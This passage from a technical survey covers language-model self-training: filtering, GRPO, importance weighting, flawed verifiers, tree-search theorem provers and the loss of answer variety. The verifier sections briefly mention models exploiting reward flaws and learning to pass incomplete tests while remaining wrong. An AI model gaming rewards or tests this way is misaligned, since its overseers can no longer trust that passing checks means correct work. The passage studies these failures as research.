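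### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

In language-model self-training, each response is checked against the correct answer to its own problem, much as Mannor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each square of their maze. Even so, most of the correct responses come from easy problems. If a model attempts two problems ten times each and solves them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it produces on average nine correct solutions to the first and one to the second. Most of its training examples then come from a problem it could already usually solve.

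Giving each problem equal total weight corrects the average but does not remove the noise. In 35 percent of such batches, the hard problem has no correct solution, and when it has only one, that solution gets as much weight as the easy problem's nine combined.

Yao and colleagues therefore changed the number of attempts. They asked which division of a fixed total would make the training gradient least noisy. If p is a problem's success rate, n its number of attempts and G the typical size of the gradient from a correct solution, the noise is at most the sum over problems of

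G² ÷ (p × n)

The sum is smallest when n is proportional to G ÷ √p. If the gradients are equal, the hard problem in the example should get three times as many attempts as the easy one, or 15 out of 20.

Taken literally, this rule would spend nearly everything on problems the model can't solve, or whose listed answers are wrong. The final rule adds a brake:

n proportional to G ÷ √(p + α/p^(β−1))

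With α = 0.001 and β = 2, for example, a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts gets a third as many attempts as one it solves once in ten.

The program estimates p and G from a set of trial responses. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new allocation raised RAFT++'s average over five benchmarks from 36.4 to 39.6 and GRPO's from 38.1 to 40.4. The model also learned two to four times as fast, measured in training updates, but this measure excludes the work of generating the trial responses. On the 7B model, the final scores hardly changed, and RAFT++ rose from 49.06 to 49.13.

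*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) leaves the number of attempts unchanged and instead weights each problem by one minus the model's current success rate, estimated from two attempts. It trains on expert solutions rather than the model's own, so the model has something to imitate even on problems it hasn't solved. On the MATH-500 benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 56.4 to 52.2, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4. GRPO scored higher, at 59.4, using eight attempts per problem.

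Filters that improve quality can make the bias worse. Tencent's third filter favors questions on which several solutions agree. This removes lucky guesses, but it also tends to favor questions the model answers reliably.

### Reusing samples after the model has changed

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers usually make several updates on each batch. These updates move the model away from the policy that generated the responses, and more training on the same batch soon stops helping, as it did with actions A, B and C.

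Importance sampling, the correction that Rubinstein used for rare events, can adjust for this. RAFT++ replaces the log-probability of each token in a correct response with

min(π_new ÷ π_old, 1 + ε)

where π_old is the token's probability when the model wrote it and π_new is its probability now. The ratio makes the old batch stand in for fresh samples. The cap stops the push once a token has gained enough. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 0.50 gets no more encouragement from that batch after it reaches 0.60.

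In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, adding the ratio and the cap raised RAFT's score on Qwen from 52.3 to 56.1. The cap was essential, because the model did worse with the ratio alone than with plain RAFT. The researchers suspect that ratios far from 1 are rare but cause very large updates.

The same problem affects fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers, where the samples never get any fresher. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analyze it with the mathematics of reward-weighted regression. Let u be the new probability of a good answer divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. The expected reward depends on the average of u, whereas imitation maximizes the average of log u. For every positive u,

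u ≥ 1 + log u

and the two sides are equal only at u = 1. Imitation therefore maximizes a lower limit on the expected reward, and the limit gets less accurate as the model changes. If an answer becomes four times as likely, the right-hand side counts only 2.4. If it becomes a tenth as likely, the right-hand side falls to −1.3, so imitation heavily penalizes dropping any good answer, even when the model has plenty of others.

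In 2025, Qin and Springenberg proposed a tighter version called *importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning*. It multiplies each log-probability by the current ratio u, so answers that the model has come to favor count for more. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared this method, with the ratio kept between 0.2 and 1.8, to its own method, which limits each update as PPO does. The two trained similarly, but the importance-weighted method ended with lower scores.

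A related method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, weights each token by its current probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced it to improve ordinary fine-tuning without outside feedback. Zhu, Su and colleagues proved that it also gives a tighter bound than ordinary imitation, but it creates a feedback loop. Likely answers get more weight, which makes them likelier still, and the model ends up learning from less and less of its data. After training on 10,000 examples, Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average on medical questions from 31.4 to 29.2, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised Dynamic Fine-Tuning's score to 42.0. On mathematics, where the feedback loop did less damage, the penalty helped with 100,000 examples but not with 30,000.

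### When the scorer is wrong

A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. *STaR* reports that this happens often when guesses are likely to be right, as on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model reasons soundly 30 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. On yes-or-no questions, half the guesses are right, so out of every 100 solutions the verifier accepts 30 sound ones and 35 lucky ones, and more than half of the training data contains bad reasoning. If a guess has only a 1 percent chance of being right, as with a numerical answer, lucky solutions make up only about 2 percent of the training data.

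*EpiCaR* mentions another cost, which is that STaR's emphasis on accuracy often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

Developers can check the reasoning, as Tencent did with its second language model, and they can also inspect the data. *RAFT* lists easier inspection as an advantage of filtering, since the accepted responses form an ordinary dataset in which a person may notice that the model has started exploiting a flaw in the reward. This is harder to do with a policy-gradient method that generates responses and trains on them in one process.

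Many tasks don't have a complete verifier at all. Xu and colleagues measured how often three partial ones went wrong on responses from two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B:

| Scorer | Accepted responses that are wrong | Rejected responses that are wrong | Wrong responses that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test cases for programming problems | 20–67% | 100% | 82–91% |
| Format and rule checks for logic puzzles | 73–78% | 100% | 35–56% |
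| The model looking for errors in its own mathematics | 44–46% | 96–97% | 9–13% |

A program that fails a test is wrong, but a program can pass every test and still contain a mistake that none of them covers. A model trained to imitate the accepted responses would therefore imitate many wrong ones. Xu and colleagues add that the problem grows during training, as the model learns to pass the existing tests.

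Their remedy is to ignore the accepted responses, except to count them, and train only against the rejected ones. They compared this method with GRPO, which rewards everything the scorer accepts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on two programming benchmarks, where both methods trained on public tests alone:

| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
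|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Rejected responses only | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

GRPO was clearly better in single attempts despite the flawed scorer, so it is the better choice here for someone who wants one answer. With many attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, while training on rejections solved far more. GRPO's gains also generalized less. After training on CodeContests, its average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks was 23.3, compared with 23.7 for the untrained model and 29.5 for training on rejections.

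It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the scorer's mistakes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a verifier that compared answers with known ones, so some of the advantage at high k may come from learning from failures, however good the scorer is. Xu and colleagues didn't test RAFT, so their experiment shows the effect of flawed acceptance on GRPO but not on pure filtering. The scorer's failure to catch wrong answers did matter in the one case where GRPO won at pass@16, Qwen3-8B on olympiad mathematics. The model's self-checks caught only 9 percent of wrong answers there, which left few to train against.

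### Follow the Winners

RAFT and GRPO both sample several responses to the same prompt. This is easy for a mathematics problem but hard for an agent that works in a live system. An agent investigating a security incident, for example, changes files and logs as it goes, and restoring the exact starting state for a second attempt can be difficult or impossible. PPO needs only one attempt per prompt, but it also has to train a critic.

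In October 2026, de Vries and colleagues offered a way around both requirements by adapting the cross-entropy method directly. Their algorithm, Follow the Winners, works as follows:

1. The model makes new runs, which go into a *replay buffer*, a store of recent runs from which the oldest drop out.
2. The program draws many small random batches of C runs from the buffer.
3. It ranks the runs in each batch by return and keeps the top K.
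4. The model trains to imitate all the winners, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

The runs in a batch can come from different tasks, so no task has to be repeated. If a single batch contained the whole buffer, step 3 would be the ordinary cross-entropy method with its sharp cutoff. Small batches soften the cutoff, because a mediocre run is sometimes selected when the other runs in its batch are worse. With C = 5 and K = 1, the best run in a large buffer gets five times the average weight, a run at the 90th percentile gets 3.3 times, and the median run gets 0.3 times. RAFT also fits this scheme. Its batch is the set of responses to one prompt, and it keeps the best response and empties its buffer for every prompt.

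However, comparing runs across tasks brings back the problem of the single threshold. A success on an easy puzzle ranks above a failure on a hard one, so easy puzzles are likely to be overrepresented among the selected runs.

The first language-model test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck after one bad move. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on five random seeds, with a buffer of 2,000 runs and batches of five, and tested them on 128 puzzles. Keeping the top one or two runs gave about the same learning speed and final success rate as GRPO and PPO. A version of REINFORCE without a critic or repeated attempts learned more slowly, and its results varied a lot between seeds.

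Keeping the top three runs in each batch raised the success rate to about 40 percent, but the rate then collapsed. Each Sokoban run either succeeds or fails, so a batch with fewer than three successes fills the remaining places with failures, which the model then imitates. If 40 percent of the runs in the buffer are successes, 68 percent of batches have fewer than three, and 37 percent of the runs kept are failures. Imitating them lowers the success rate, so the next selection includes more failures. If only the top run were kept (K = 1), just 8 percent of batches would have no success. A fixed rule that accepts only solved puzzles would have avoided the problem. A relative threshold suits the graded scores of Tetris but is risky when the reward only records success or failure.

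The second test, Search-R1, asks a model to answer factual questions using a search tool. Trained by keeping one winner from each batch of four, Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 35.5 percent of more than 50,000 test questions, averaged over three training runs. The published scores for the same model are 32.5 percent with PPO and 33.6 percent with GRPO. De Vries and colleagues took those scores from the original Search-R1 paper instead of repeating the training, and they describe their method as matching PPO and GRPO, not beating them.

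## Tree search with language models: formal proofs and ordinary text

Most language-model self-training replaces the tree search used in Hex and Go with a simple filter on the model's answers. Some researchers kept the search. It worked in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step, but it has been much harder to use for reasoning in ordinary text.

### A proof as a one-player game

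Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The state is the list of statements still to prove, called *goals*. A move is a *tactic*, a command that Lean either rejects or carries out, replacing a goal with simpler ones. The player wins when no goals remain.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of proving that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic for induction on k replaces this goal with two. The first, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, follows directly from n ≤ m. The second is to prove the statement for k + 1, assuming it for k. A rewriting tactic turns this goal into the statement for k, which is already assumed, and another tactic closes it.

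Lample and colleagues list several differences between theorem proving and board games. A Go position has at most 362 legal moves, but a tactic can contain any mathematical expression, so the language model has to propose a few candidates. If a tactic creates several goals, all of them need proofs. A bad tactic can also leave a goal that is impossible to prove, whereas a weak move in Go doesn't necessarily lose the game.

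### Expert iteration on Lean's library

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran expert iteration with a 774-million-parameter language model. Their search repeatedly picks the most promising state in the tree, samples eight tactics from the model, and tests them in Lean, stopping after 512 such expansions. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes an earlier version of this search that ranked states by the probability the model gave to the tactics leading to them. Polu and colleagues also trained the model to estimate how many more tactics a goal needs, and their search tries the goals with the lowest estimates first.

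As a simplified example of what search adds, suppose a proof needs ten particular tactics and the model picks the right one 30 percent of the time at each step. A single attempt without search succeeds about six times in a million. If the model samples eight tactics in every state, the right one is among them 94 percent of the time, and it is among them at all ten steps 55 percent of the time. But a tree with eight branches at each of ten steps has over a billion possible paths, so a search limited to 512 expansions needs good estimates of which states to expand.

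In each round, the program ran one proof search for each of about 25,000 statements from Lean's library. The researchers then retrained the starting model on human proofs and all the proofs found so far. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out library theorems that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3 to 62.6 percent. Retraining also worked much better than using the same computation for more searches with an unchanged model.

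This loop differs from the one in Hex and Go, where even lost games supplied moves to imitate. Polu and colleagues' model learned tactics only from completed proofs. The method is therefore partly filtered self-training, with search used to produce more completed proofs to train on.

Formal mathematics also has no opponent that improves along with the player. If every statement is too hard, the program finds no proofs and has nothing to learn from. Polu and colleagues supplied statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, and the model proved the easier ones first and then harder ones. Fern and colleagues had started with easy planning problems for the same reason.

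### Searching several goals at once

Lample and colleagues designed a search closer to AlphaZero's. Each simulation chooses a tactic for a goal and then continues into all the goals the tactic creates. If a tactic creates two goals with estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of being provable, its value is the product, 0.45. Multiplying the chances treats the goals as independent, which the researchers call a simplification.

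Their system, trained only on human proofs, proved 65.4 percent of a held-out set of theorems in Metamath, another proof system, compared with a previous best of 56.5 percent. Training on its own searches raised the figure to 82.6 percent, but those searches included attempts on the same held-out theorems. The system was given no proofs of these theorems, but it had practiced on them, so the higher figure doesn't measure performance on new theorems. On a set of Lean problems, the method raised the previous best from 31 to 42 percent with a similar amount of computation.

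### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's training method, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). To get enough practice problems, the developers had a Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and every verified result helped train its language model. Allowing disproofs is useful because the program can still learn from a statement if a translation error makes it false.

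At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof continued training during the contest. It generated variations of the contest problems and learned from the ones it could prove, until it found a full solution. The variations gave it successful proofs to train on before it could solve the original problem.

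The method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. The researchers note limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia (2025). *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar tree search in Harmonic's prover, which also reasons in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that this prover performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad.

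Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built a small open prover in the style of AlphaProof, with 1.7 billion parameters. They tested it on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, and compared it with models that write a whole proof before Lean checks it. All had 32 attempts per problem:

| Prover | Parameters | Method | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP's model | 1.7 billion | Tree search | 79.9% |
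| Kimina-Prover-RL | 1.7 billion | Whole proofs | 76.6% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | Whole proofs | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | Whole proofs | 84.6% |

Tree search does slightly better than the model of the same size, but the two use different amounts of computation. Each REAP attempt is a search with up to 8,192 simulations, and a separate 8-billion-parameter model selects useful library theorems for it.

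### The provers of 2026

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a more general Google DeepMind system that uses AlphaProof as a tool. A general language model writes a proof with gaps and can call AlphaProof to fill them. In one attempt on an open problem from Paul Erdős, AlphaProof proved all but one of the steps. The language model broke the remaining step into simpler ones, and after more revisions AlphaProof proved those too.

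The full system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. A basic agent that only alternates between writing and checking later solved the same nine, though at higher cost on the harder ones. That test can't show whether the basic agent would have solved all nine, or any others, if the researchers had started with it on the whole list.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested another simple loop, from Meta. A general language model edits a Lean file and gets the errors after each edit. If the final check rejects the proof, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues from the same file. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, in one run per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad. REAP's much smaller model solved 21 of 660 Putnam problems. This difference mostly reflects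 the models and budgets, so it is little evidence against tree search.

A better comparison uses five Erdős problems and the same general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in every system:

| System | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus, with AlphaProof | 76% | $317 |
| Its basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

On a sixth problem, the full system did better than both simple loops, and all sixteen of h1's attempts failed. These results show that a simple loop can compete with a system that includes tree search, but there are too few problems to conclude that tree search is useless.

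These loops spend a long time repairing one proof, rather than just generating many independent proofs and keeping the valid ones. On the same five problems, one long attempt with h1 reached an 82.5 percent success rate at an average cost of $138, including failures. Three shorter attempts cost $202 to reach the same rate, although repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets.

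Other recent systems also favor feedback and revision. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to use tools during training, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compared its own group of agents with Aristotle on turning the same two research papers into Lean proofs. Its agents completed every target, while Aristotle left gaps in both papers after more than 40 hours on one and 24 on the other. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes the strongest current systems, formal and informal, as typically built around agents.

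All this concerns how the models look for proofs after training. A simple loop could still use a model trained on data generated with tree search. Moalla and colleagues call most of the leading models black boxes and note that Google DeepMind has not named the model behind one of its recent provers.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's method on ordinary text while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the attempt among its failures. The developers prompted the model to tag separate reasoning steps so that a search could branch between them. A value model guided Monte Carlo tree search toward answers, and the developers trained both models on the results before searching again.

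The report gives two reasons why this didn't scale. First, the number of possible continuations was enormous. The developers limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could trap the model in a poor line of reasoning. Second, they found it hard to train a value model to judge individual steps. Its errors affected every later choice, and repeated rounds of search and training didn't bring the steady improvement seen in Go.

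Judging a half-finished solution without a good value model takes a lot of computation. One can have the language model finish it several times and count the correct answers, but with 16 completions and a true success rate of 30 percent, the estimate is typically off by about 11 percentage points. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used this method to search for a solution to one mathematics problem. A single search tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, so 20 million tokens would cover more than 2,000 complete attempts of that length. The search also kept backtracking from steps it had already rated highly, though the researchers had not tuned it extensively.

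DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning on complete responses. R1-Zero, an early version of the model, came to use words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as at the start of training. The final R1 can check its work, go back and try another approach within one response, so it does some searching without a separate tree. It solved 79.8 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, in single attempts. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised this to 86.7 percent. For GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, a similar vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

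DeepSeek's failure with tree search applies to one way of training, and its report says this doesn't rule out the approach. It adds that tree search can improve answers after training if a value model already exists. Scoring individual steps also helped DeepSeek choose among finished responses, but during large-scale training the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

*DeepSearch* (2025) is a partial counterexample, because it uses tree search while training a model on text. It branches every 256 tokens, which avoids having to define a reasoning step. Solutions are limited to 16,384 tokens, so the tree is at most 64 steps deep. Of the four step lengths tested, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best balance between exploration, stable training and computation. This shows that suitable steps keep the number of possible continuations manageable, but comparing step lengths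 can't show how much the search improves on ordinary sampling.

### What proofs offer that text does not

| Condition | Go | Formal proofs | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact result of a move | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only as more text |
| Possible moves | At most 362 | Unlimited | Unlimited, with no natural unit |
| Check on each move | The rules reject illegal moves | Lean rejects invalid tactics | Usually none |
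| Training data for values | The result of every game | Lengths of completed proofs, and goals left unproved | Final answers, or costly completions |
| Final verdict | Cheap and certain | Cheap and certain | Cheap only for some tasks |
| Suitable practice | Self-play | A supply of statements | A supply of checkable problems |

Formal proofs also have unlimited moves, and search worked there, so the size of the space can't fully explain DeepSeek's failure. Lean makes the space easier to handle by rejecting invalid tactics immediately. It also lets a program recognize when two tactics lead to the same goals. REAP merges these duplicates and discards tactics that lead back to an earlier state. A text search, however, treats two sentences that express the same idea as different states, and can waste compute exploring both.

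Even a perfect checker doesn't make values easy to learn, because a goal that a search failed to prove may be false or may have needed a longer search. Polu and colleagues used such goals as negative examples while acknowledging that some might be provable. But Lean has verified the steps of every completed proof, whereas a correct answer in ordinary text can follow from bad reasoning.

Provers that don't use tree search still depend heavily on the checker. Moalla and colleagues ran the general coding agent Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model on 100 advanced algebra problems, and it solved 63. Adding their own instructions and Lean tools raised this to 73. With the same model, h1, which keeps the model working after a failed check, solved 83.

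### Searching with larger steps

Some tree searches now branch between plans or whole agents. AlphaProof Nexus keeps a collection of unfinished proofs and chooses which to develop with a formula related to AlphaGo Zero's. Since Lean checks only whether a proof is complete, a cheaper language model ranks the unfinished ones by how promising they look. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) replaces the numerical score for each state with two language-model agents, one that picks a strategy and another that tries to carry it out. When an agent gets stuck, *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for proofs in cryptography, starts new agents from earlier points in the proof and passes on what the failed attempt revealed.

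Training can also make the steps larger without changing the search design. As REAP's model learned, its proofs needed fewer tactics, but each tactic did more, often combining several operations. Wang and colleagues interpret this partly as better planning and partly as computation moving from the search into the individual tactics. Larger steps make a tree shallower but leave fewer points where the search can switch to another path. In the DeepSearch experiments, longer steps made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

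## Loss of variety when language models are selected repeatedly

A language model that trains on its own correct answers usually becomes more accurate but gives less varied answers. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show this loss, so researchers track it with two other measures.

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Two equally likely options give an entropy of 1 bit. A 60–40 split gives 0.97, a 95–5 split gives 0.29, and a single certain option gives 0. For language models, researchers usually average the entropy over the choices of the next token. This average can be misleading because it can stay high when a model varies its wording but always uses the same method.

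The other measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, which was also used in the experiments on learning from wrong answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but with eight attempts per problem the first model reaches 99.6 percent and the second stays at 50.

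### How equally good solutions disappear

Suppose a model can solve a problem by two correct methods, and uses method A 60 percent of the time and method B 40 percent. Exact success conditioning would keep that ratio through any number of rounds, because both methods always work and so each round multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

A small sample doesn't reliably preserve the ratio. If the model makes five attempts and then adopts the shares of each method among them, there is a 9 percent chance that all five use the same method and the other disappears immediately. Otherwise, the shares change randomly from round to round. On average, the chance that two fresh answers use different methods shrinks by a fifth each round, from 48 percent at the start to 5 percent after ten rounds. With 1,000 attempts per round, it would still be above 47 percent after ten rounds. This drift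 favors neither method, so A eventually takes over in 60 percent of cases and B in 40 percent.

Training in small steps adds a bias toward the more common method. Suppose the model uses method A 30 percent of the time, uses method B 20 percent of the time, and is wrong the other half. A then makes up 60 percent of the successes and B 40 percent. The first imitation step raises each method's raw score in proportion to its share of the successes minus its current probability. That difference is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 for A and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for B. The ratio of A to B would stay the same only if both scores rose equally, so it shifts toward A. If training continues on the same batch, later steps correct this, because the target is still 60–40. But if the model generates fresh attempts after every step, A's larger share becomes part of the new target.

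*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives this effect for GRPO. For two methods A and B, the expected change in log(π(A)/π(B)) at each update is proportional to π(A) − π(B), so the more probable method's lead grows faster as it gets larger. A rare method is also seldom sampled. With eight attempts per problem, a method with a probability of 1 percent appears in only about 8 percent of batches, and in the others it tends to lose probability to the methods that did appear.

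One experiment tested for this loss of variety in a policy that chooses among 20 outputs, three of them correct. Each run applied 300 GRPO updates, with five runs from each of three starting points. When the correct outputs began in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate every run, and the entropy among the three fell to about 16 percent of its maximum. With a milder imbalance of 1.5:1.2:1, the same output dominated every run. When all three began equally likely, one still came to dominate each run, but which one varied. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the loss of variety did not show up in the reward.

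Losing B does harm when A fails on some problems, as it often does. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, give the example of deciding whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11. A model can compare the numbers from left to right or do the arithmetic. To decide whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0, it has to do the arithmetic. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO all push such rarer methods toward zero probability unless something holds the policy near its starting point. This can happen without chance because the common method solves more of the training problems. Even exact success conditioning would favor it if the policy couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart.

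### Measurements on language models

In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, token entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, which learns only from correct responses, than under GRPO. This happened with both the Qwen and the LLaMA model. RAFT++ began to improve more slowly once its entropy had settled at a low level, which let GRPO overtake it. The researchers think learning from wrong answers helps a model keep exploring.

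Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote four shorter versions of each of about 145,000 proofs. The program picked the shortest valid version and used it for training if it cut the length by at least 20 percent. For comparison, the researchers took the model after two rounds and continued with a form of GRPO, using the relative reduction in length as the reward. The table gives the average reduction, counting only the best of 1 or 32 attempts:

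| Training | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then GRPO | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

GRPO did far better than the third round of expert iteration on single attempts, but the third round did better with 32 attempts. On PutnamBench, GRPO lost most of the first two rounds' gains at 32 attempts.

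The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is how often the model generated new training data. Gu and colleagues' expert iteration generated a very large batch three times. RAFT++ generated a much smaller batch at every iteration and ran for about 100 iterations before it slowed down. Frequent small batches give chance and the bias toward common solutions more opportunities to reduce variety. When two methods refresh their data equally often, as RAFT++ and GRPO did, the one that also learns from failures keeps more variety.

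Neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different measures. GRPO had also improved the proof-shortening model much more on single attempts, so expert iteration might have lost as much variety if it had produced the same improvement.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Training that only narrows what a model does may not teach it anything new. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the limit set by the first policy's support matters less than which solutions the model produces in a feasible number of attempts.

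Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

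With many attempts, a model also makes many lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the original model had solved 25 problems in less than 5 percent of its attempts, and 24 of these had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can. Their tests mostly used GRPO, but filtered self-training learns from the same kind of sampled successes and faces the same limit.

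Agents that use tools looked like a possible exception, since ordinary text contains few examples of such work. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested 14 pairs of original and finished models on three agent benchmarks. They gave the original models a simple prompt and a forgiving interface for calling tools. On the online-shopping benchmark WebShop, Gemma-4-31B divided the tasks like this over 128 attempts:

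| Outcome | Original model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The finished model was much more dependable on a quarter of the tasks but failed completely on far more. The original model overtook it after about three attempts. Across all pairs and benchmarks, retries helped the original model more in 36 of 42 cases. This test is harder to interpret than the one by Yue and colleagues, because the developers haven't fully disclosed how they trained the finished models, and Oh and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning.

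Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) got a different result in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, where they controlled all of the models' training data. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems of the familiar length, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could occasionally solve, did raise pass@128. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. Training on much harder problems didn't bring these gains.

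So training can extend what a model can do if it starts with problems at the edge of the model's ability. Polu and colleagues' prover similarly worked up from easy statements to harder ones. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), small models that could reliably carry out every step of a task still failed to learn the whole task if they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest number of worked examples got them started, reinforcement learning brought large gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a model that produces no correct samples for a problem needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards.

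Such extensions seem rare in released models. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight answers per problem, and split each improvement into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had answered wrongly all eight times. The third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Even that overcounts new abilities, because a model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will still fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5 percent still counted as new abilities after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

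*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found similar results in a smaller test. When it always chose the most probable token, a model solved 29 GSM8K problems only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts when it sampled tokens at random instead. The study also suggests that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that on familiar kinds of problems, the usual training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and often reduces coverage somewhat. It also suggests that this training can add abilities when the model already has the component skills and sometimes succeeds on slightly easier problems.

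Researchers still dispute whether much longer training changes this. Its supporters report that it expands the set of solvable problems. Yang's sample included one such model, ProRL v2, and its whole gain in physics at its training length came from finishing in time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that canceled a long run because its trained model solved 19 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, against 20 for the original. Canceling saved money but left the effect of the long run untested. The larger comparisons also used open models with at most about 35 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the biggest training runs at the leading companies.

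### Remedies

The noise added in Tetris experiments widened the distribution from which the program drew whole policies. Remedies for language models add or protect variety at several points.

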